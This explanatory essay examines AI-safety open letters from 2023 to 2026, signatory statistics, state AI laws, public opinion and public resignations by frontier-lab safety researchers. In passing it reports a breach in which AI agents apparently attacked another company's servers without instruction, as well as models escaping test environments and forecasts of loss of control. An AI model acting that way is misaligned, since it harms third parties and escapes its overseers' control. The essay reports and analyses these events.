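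The principles did not require anyone to act. They set no test for whether a developer was cutting corners and no penalty if it was, and developers later wrote safety rules that let them relax safeguards when a rival did. A California resolution from 2023, which LegiScan reproduces, recites all 23 principles. This is direct evidence that lawmakers had read them, but the recital does not oblige companies to follow them.

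### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, was the first of these letters to ask companies to stop doing something. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. If they did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Other AI research could continue.

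In the letter, FLI quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power, and replied, "That point is now."

Two parts of the request were hard to carry out. FLI gave no measure of a model's power, so a developer could not have known for certain whether its next training run was allowed. Six months was also very little time to agree on rules, find auditors and show that future systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment at first. No developer paused, and within weeks Google had merged its two main AI laboratories to compete better.

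### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found that almost none of the early signatories they heard from had signed with much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". For a class at MIT that spring, the pair had emailed 143 early signatories, mostly from the first hundred with public addresses, along with nearly all the early ones from MIT. They received 37 contributions (26%) and spoke to 21 people.

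Some signatories disagreed with much more than the letter's timetable. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described, and several talked mainly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

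The signatories wanted to draw attention to the issue. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. James Koppel, who feared extinction, wanted to persuade even one more person to take the risk seriously. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being careful. A company that fears looking weak if it slows down could point to the thousands of experts who asked it to.

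Signing the letter was similar to voting for a party when you dislike half of its programme but want to send a message about the other half. As Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, put it, "You weigh it up." The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts wanted more caution, but not that they wanted this pause or believed in the dangers FLI emphasised.

The study is small, and its participants chose to reply. People who felt awkward about having signed may have been keener to explain themselves, while those who fully agreed may have seen nothing to add. Struckman and Kupiec also recruited heavily at their own university. But even an unrepresentative sample can show that signatories like Vardi exist, and all the participants agreed that AI was developing too quickly.

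### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help.

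The statement named a much worse danger than the pause letter's headline did, yet more powerful people signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories, alongside Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Ilya Sutskever. No leader at Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed.

The pause letter asked for a more specific commitment than the extinction statement did. A chief executive who signed the letter would have had to stop the company's most important work or admit to ignoring a warning they had signed. The extinction statement called for making the risk a priority but let signatories decide what that involved. Bengio could read it as a reason to slow down, and an executive could read it as a reason to build safe AI before somebody else built a dangerous one. It also didn't say how likely extinction was, so people who put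 the chance at 1% or at 50% could sign it honestly.

Judged by its own aim, the statement did well. The heads of three frontier developers signed it, so nobody could plausibly dismiss the fear of extinction as something only outsiders felt. Its effect on companies is much harder to find. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team five weeks later, but it had probably been planning a four-year research programme for longer than that. Researchers in general did not become more worried either. In the AI Impacts surveys, their average estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and October 2023.

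### A ban with two conditions

By 2025, FLI was asking for more, with a far broader coalition behind it. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on October 22. Governments could lift the ban only after "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

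*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters who agree on little else, including the Trump ally Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser to the Pope. Its list of notable signatories includes no head of a frontier developer. This is unsurprising, since, according to the preamble, many leading companies have the stated goal of building what the statement would forbid.

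Even supporters described the statement differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it". Both readings are possible because the statement does not define either condition. If consensus means that most researchers expect a good outcome, the field had arguably reached it in 2023, when 68% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A stricter standard, that hardly any serious researcher sees a substantial chance of extinction, may not be met for decades.

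Enforcement would also be difficult because developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities. They might not know that a training run would produce superintelligence until it had. Regulators would need something they could measure in advance, such as computing power, but better training methods keep reducing the amount needed. Regulators would also lack a reference model like the one named in the pause letter.

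No government has imposed the prohibition. Almost a year after the statement, Pachocki was still directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The letter avoided asking anyone to stop. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Unlike FLI's letters, it was open only to people working at companies that develop frontier AI.

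Its argument has four steps:

1. Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
2. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.
3. Society may therefore need a way to buy time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.
4. The technical and political tools for slowing down together do not exist, so the American government should support an international effort to develop them.

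The request is for preparations for *automated* AI research, rather than AI development in general, before anyone has reported an emergency. People who expect an emergency soon and people who think one unlikely can both support such preparations. But an agreement to put emergency measures in place does not settle who may use them, or when.

Before a country agreed to limit automated research, it would want to know whether its rival was secretly continuing. Inspectors would need a way to tell a large training run from ordinary use of the same chips, without copying the developer's secrets. Building and testing such methods could take years, while the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. This timing is the best argument for the letter's cautious approach, because a government that waits for clear proof of danger may then have no means of acting on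 it.

Many people missed the distinction between wanting a pause and wanting the option of one. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC11, opened by saying that staff wanted the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

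### What the signatories agreed on

Their personal comments varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approaching acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people "must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, The Decoder reported, but he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

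*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collected other reactions from signatories. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now said, "I kind of wish it was harder". Penington also mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Companies that privately agreed to delay their products might be breaking the law, which is one reason for employees to address the government.

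Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and it had written something similar before the 2023 pause letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The employees who signed the letter were therefore not revolting against management. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former staff asked for freedom to criticise their companies, was closer to a revolt. Some critics argue that such letters serve the companies' interests.

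### How many employees signed?

A saved copy of the first day's list from *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported the same total. Of these signatories, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from smaller or less represented companies. Willison noted that the list had grown to 1,324 signatories by August 2, including Sutskever.

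Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the first evening's signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn relies on people to update their own profiles, so it may count some who have left and miss others who never joined the site. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's website for company names, which may explain why his figures are higher than those in the saved list. The Google figure has a bigger flaw, because the numerator could include signatories from anywhere in Google, including its cloud business, while the denominator is far too small to cover the whole company. Google has well over 100,000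 employees, and measured against all of them, the share would be below 0.2%.

These shares also cover more than researchers, because both the signatories and the LinkedIn totals include people in sales, recruitment and operations. If researchers signed more often than their colleagues, the share among them would be higher than the table shows. Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

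The 96% who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Many may not have seen it on its first day, or may never sign anything, so a missing signature is much weaker evidence of someone's views than a signature. The threefold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably too large to be explained by errors in the LinkedIn figures, but it need not reflect a difference in worry. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic had signed, so their staff could be confident that signing would not hurt their careers.

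Signing was easier than acting on the same beliefs. Jacob Coxon signed on the first day and resigned from Anthropic in September.

### Did the letter understate the danger?

Nate Soares, president of MIRI, went through the letter clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. He welcomed the admission that automated research could get out of hand, but called the letter as a whole "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future, though this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%. He wrote that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it immediately.

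His range leaves out everyone who puts the risk below 2%, and estimates above 90% are far from typical. The median in AI Impacts' survey is 5%, which would still be enough to close a bridge. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because each developer expects its rivals to respond to a pause by building more dangerous models, while nobody responds to a bridge closure by opening a more dangerous bridge next to it.

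Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". A reader might take it to mean current problems, such as models escaping from their test computers, while some signatories meant the risk that AI might replace humanity. He did not think that security measures and oversight, which the letter calls for time to strengthen, could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

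Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too weak and preferred Soares's version of the request, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. The comments support him, since two people who signed would probably not have signed Soares's version. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and Sawyer doubted that even pacing had value.

There is less reason to think the letter had to be so vague about the danger. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a sentence with the word "extinction" in it because it asked nothing specific of them. A letter could have combined that sentence with the 2026 request for tools. Some employees might have refused to sign it, but nobody tested how many.

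Milder wording also makes it harder to tell what signatories want, and a count of signatures doesn't show this. Suppose that out of 1,000 employees, 100 want a slowdown now and another 300 want only the option. A letter demanding a slowdown would get at most 100 signatures, all from people who want one now. A letter requesting the option could get 400, but a legislator reading it couldn't tell that 100 of those people want immediate action. The 76 public comments on the actual letter's website help clarify what signatories want, though most left none.

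### Did the letters change what companies did?

The 2026 letter came a few weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their training pauses in August. The Hugging Face breach is enough to explain OpenAI's pause without the letter, since Axios reported on July 30 that Altman had already described the breach as forcing the company to pause training. The breach also helps explain why so many people signed the letter.

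Anthropic's position also predated the letter. On June 4 the company had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to announce a delay in November, as Reiner hoped the 2023 letter would do for cautious companies. Reiner thought companies had slowed down after the pause letter, but admitted to Struckman and Kupiec that "it's impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster" without it.

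The word "pacing" did spread. Amodei used it in the titles of his September and November essays, and five state legislators used it on September 3 in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The legislators called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent checks. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their proposal goes further than the employees' request five weeks earlier that the government make coordination possible, because it asks the companies to coordinate without waiting for the government.

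### State laws and federal reluctance

The legislators who signed that statement had sponsored frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

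These laws overlap with what the pause letter asked of governments, which included independent audits and tracking of powerful systems, but that doesn't show that the letter led to them. Legislators could also draw on lobbyists, earlier bills and three years of news about AI. They had written all three laws before the 2026 letter appeared. Records from the bills' drafting would be better evidence of influence than the overlap.

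None of these requirements limits how fast a company may develop AI, but they could help a future government do so, because a government cannot pace work it knows nothing about. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the 2026 letter, made the same point when he called for more transparency about training and how companies use models internally. But an audit in 2028 may come too late if the forecasts of automated research in 2027 are right.

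The federal government has been willing to interfere with particular products. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The letter's organisers seem to have noticed this, since their request begins by mentioning existing work to monitor model releases. Mowshowitz reads that opening as an attempt to present pacing to the White House as an extension of its own policy.

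Rules about releases do not control development, though, and would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. Treasury Secretary Bessent answered in September that the United States could not pause development because China would not. The letter had not requested a pause, but an administration that thinks a joint slowdown is impossible has little reason to spend money preparing for one.

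One reader of Mowshowitz's post predicted this difficulty. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they wanted Altman back. A government can ignore such letters more easily, the reader said, and this one dislikes giving international bodies a say over important technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that the letters are useful because officials know they lack expertise and want credible people to point to. Both may be right, since a letter can help officials who already want to act even if it doesn't persuade the rest.

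### What Americans think

Public opinion is closer to the letters than federal policy is. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found this in all five. It includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

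None of these questions asked people to choose a policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about a job, a child's homework or an electricity bill, and may want stricter rules but not a pause. "Somewhat concerned" also covers people who rarely think about AI.

FLI polled Americans about policy when it launched its 2025 statement, and 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that does not follow, because some of the 95% may have had no opinion and others may have wanted America to race under stricter rules. FLI was also campaigning for the ban that its poll asked about, so the result needs confirmation from a neutral pollster.

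It would be difficult to show that the letters moved public opinion. A pollster would need to ask the same question just before and just after a letter, with no other important AI news in between. In July 2026, the letter and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach came only a week apart. The Center for AI Safety's press release from May 2023 cites a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The question differs from Quinnipiac's, so the two results do not show how much concern has grown since then. But most Americans were apparently uneasy before the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement warning of extinction.

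## Why do some researchers resign in public while others stay?

Researchers who resign in protest and colleagues who stay often agree about the danger. They disagree mostly about whether one person can do more to reduce it inside a frontier developer or outside. The public resignations since Hinton's have also had different causes, and several had nothing to do with machines escaping human control.

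### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever, his co-lead on the Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, so he was objecting to OpenAI rather than to building frontier models.

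Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which could have cost him $2 million, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. After the news site Vox revealed the agreements in May, Altman said they embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

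The threat could deter former employees even if OpenAI never carried it out. For someone with $1 million in equity, a perceived 5% chance of losing it over one critical post is an expected loss of $50,000. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

### The "Right to Warn"

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

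1. Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

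The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed.

California's SB 53 made part of the list law. Since January 2026, frontier developers in the state may not silence or punish covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to a manager, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude someone who trains models. It does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper or posts on social media. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

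Staff who share confidential material still risk their jobs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Without knowing what they shared and with whom, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was punishing a warning or protecting a legitimate secret.

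### Different reasons in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned in the same week of February 2026 for reasons that had little in common, though many press accounts presented them together as researchers quitting because AI was dangerous.

Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Gizmodo quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in an organisation under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry, and he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing.

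Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI after two years as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that relying on advertising would tempt the company to exploit this information. She did not think advertisements were wrong in themselves, and proposed other ways to pay for free access. Her concerns about privacy and manipulation would apply even if models never became more capable.

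A month later, Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, left over the company's dealings with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). Counting all three departures as "safety resignations" would suggest a consensus that did not exist.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, spent about three years researching how to pretrain AI models, nearly all of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

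He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first, despite the risk. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take on everyone's behalf. He argued that trying to solve alignment at high speed should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

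He also told TIME, in an interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Anthropic's staff debated these risks openly. OpenAI leaked more, so people there spoke less freely and he found it harder to tell what executives thought. That weakens his charge against OpenAI a little, since some colleagues may have worried without saying so.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners somewhere. He called the company "irresponsible" for taking part in the race, and did not allege a broken rule or a hidden accident. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under.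 Axios called him a whistleblower, but his case is an argument that anyone can examine without secret documents.

He told TIME that progress was obviously speeding up and was not under control, citing AI's recent results in mathematics and the Hugging Face breach. No single breakthrough led him to resign. In his most quoted sentence, he reported that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", without giving a probability. He himself predicted that models escaping human control is "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act. He also spoke of "a decent chance" that everything goes wrong but did not put a number on it.

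Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving. Employees must stay six months before any of it vests, and he resigned after four, weeks before the company expected to sell shares to the public. A veteran who resigns keeps whatever has already vested, so a recent recruit can lose more by leaving. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which gives him some interest in the industry's success, although his call for a halt is unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

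At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to use powerful internal models to speed up the development of their successors. He was optimistic about an agreement among American companies, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. When asked whether he regretted his own work, he said, "Definitely", and added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

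### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

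Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% median that researchers gave in an AI Impacts survey when asked about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than that comparison suggests, because the survey question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people lose power but survive, whereas he was writing about everyone dying within ten years. His figure is a personal judgement, and no data exist from which to calculate it. His statement about the missing plan is more useful evidence, because he runs the work and would know, but it concerns future systems. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026, reported that he considers current models low-risk.

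Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said he was posting in a personal capacity. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Senior staff may worry more because they see unreleased models and know how fast the next ones are improving. But people who joined Anthropic early, and so had time to become senior, often joined because they already feared AI. Comparing senior and junior employees who arrived in the same year with similar views would help separate the two explanations. Marks offered no figures. Among AI researchers in general, veterans were somewhat less worried than the rest, according to AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

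### Why this resignation reached so many people

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's drew about one million in two days, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, treats Coxon's views as 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

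His colleagues' replies made the story harder to dismiss. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Newport found them more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before. Anthropic had also presented itself as the careful company, and most earlier criticism from departing staff had been directed at OpenAI.

Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

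Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready for the message because it had turned against data centres. Several polling series show majority opposition emerging in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about electricity prices. That explains why voters might distrust AI companies, but it doesn't explain as well why they would listen to a warning about extinction. The Hugging Face breach only two months earlier is a more direct explanation, because it gave readers a real case of AI agents attacking another company without anyone telling them to.

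Chance probably helped too. Lichtenberg describes research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it. Cascades can spread true or false claims, and a small accident of timing can start one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was right or wrong.

### David Robinson and "iterative deployment"

Less than a month later, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He repeated on American public radio that the company's culture was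 "broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

Robinson's argument is about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, watches for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. Learning from mistakes works only if every mistake is recoverable. A company can learn from a chatbot's bad advice without much harm, but the breach of another company's servers was more serious, and nobody knows how serious the next failure will be.

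OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, and its pause of some training that August supports the claim. But the reply does not address Robinson's objection that improving safeguards after each failure will no longer be enough.

Robinson's proposed standard, the rigour of a nuclear plant, would be hard to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave before they switch it on, but AI developers have no comparable theory of their models. Requiring them to prove a model safe in advance might therefore stop frontier development altogether. Robinson's critics would call that a flaw in his standard, though Coxon might see it as the standard's purpose.

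### Bengio's case for leaving

On October 8, in an essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neither the United States nor China, and none of the companies, is ready to build such powerful AI safely.
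2. Safety teams inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the main goal of shipping the next model.
3. The chief executives speak about the danger but do not act like people who believe they have a choice.
4. Government rules will probably not arrive in time.
5. Organisations outside the race, including his own, could build safer AI if they had more time and more people.

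Bengio says he does not judge those who stay, and concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public. He asks them to consider whether they are believing what they need to believe to keep doing work they love, as he says he once did. The question is fair, but a safety researcher's reasons for staying can be good even if they are also comfortable to believe. Bengio also has an interest in the answer, since he is recruiting for LawZero.

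His last step is now more plausible, since he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. That would pay for many researchers, but building a model as large as the leading ones would take the further billions he plans to raise.

### The case for staying

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, but he writes sympathetically about the dilemma of those who stay. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many safety researchers feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

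The fear of a worse replacement matters more in some jobs than in others. Suppose a careful safety researcher finds 20 serious flaws a year and her replacement would find 15. By staying, she finds only five more a year than her replacement would. If the company took six months to fill her post, it would find 12.5 fewer flaws in the first year. A vacancy left by a pretraining researcher like Coxon has the opposite effect, because it slows the race slightly. His resignation is therefore easier to justify than Hubinger's would be, even if they fully agree about the risk.

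Bengio's appeal is stronger if many researchers accept it together, because a company can replace one researcher but would struggle to replace a hundred of its best at once. But the most worried employees would presumably leave first, and some companies have more of them than others. Anthropic's staff, for instance, signed *Pacing the Frontier* at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. If people resigned in the same proportions, the company with the most worried staff would fall behind, and its rivals would have more influence over how the race ends.

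People who stay can also see models that outsiders cannot. They can test a system before its release, notice that a training environment rewards cheating, and tell colleagues who have the power to change it. They can sometimes speak publicly too, as Hubinger and Marks did, and those posts carried weight because both still worked at Anthropic. But Coxon described colleagues who had stopped expecting to change anything, kept quiet, and made their own work as safe as possible. Someone in that position uses little of the influence that is supposed to justify staying.

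Benton took a middle course and joined the outside evaluators at METR. He argues that politicians will not be willing to restrain development while only company employees can see how fast it is moving. He writes that independent evaluators and stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses could change that. Working at METR lets him keep some access without helping to build the next model, but the companies still decide how much METR may see and publish.

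### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, which can differ from one company and one job to another:

| | Leaving looks better if | Staying looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| Power over decisions | Leaders overrule safety staff when a launch is at stake | Safety staff can delay a launch or change a training run |
| Effect of safety work | It mainly makes the next model easier to sell | It prevents failures that would otherwise happen |
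| Replacement | Somebody equally careful would take the job | The job would stay empty or go to someone careless |
| Public warnings | They lead to new rules or changes in company policy | People forget them within weeks |
| Work outside | Evaluators and non-profits have money and access | Only the companies have the models and computers |
| Time left | Outside projects have years to mature | The decisive models will arrive in a year or two |

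Safety staff have had a mixed record of influencing their companies. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received far less computing power than it was promised, and The Next Web reports that the company broke up two more safety teams, in October 2024 and February 2026. But both Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted training in 2026 to improve their safeguards. An employee who helped bring about either decision probably did more good than most people who resign.

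Kokotajlo's public departure is the clearest success. After his refusal to sign and the reporting that followed, OpenAI dropped a policy that had discouraged its former staff from speaking. Coxon reached far more people, but nobody has yet traced a new law or a company decision to his resignation. Anthropic's delay in November came after he resigned, but it also followed new employee letters, incidents and political pressure, so the timing is weak evidence that his resignation caused it.

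The forecast of automated research in 2027 can be a reason to stay or to resign. A safety researcher who believes it may feel that the coming months are the only ones in which inside influence matters, and stay for that reason. But a pretraining researcher who believes it has an equally urgent reason to stop helping to build more powerful models. Both have to decide before they know whether the forecast is right.

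### Why neither group speaks for the staff

People who resign in public are unusual because they need strong opinions, enough savings or another job to go to, and a willingness to annoy former friends. Somebody whose work visa depends on the company may share every one of Coxon's fears and stay. Most of the others who leave never write an essay about it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four safety or ethics leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. They should not be counted as protesters without their stated reasons. Some departing researchers prefer another developer. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic in 2024, and he and OpenAI's former safety lead Lilian Weng later joined the start-up Thinking Machines, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

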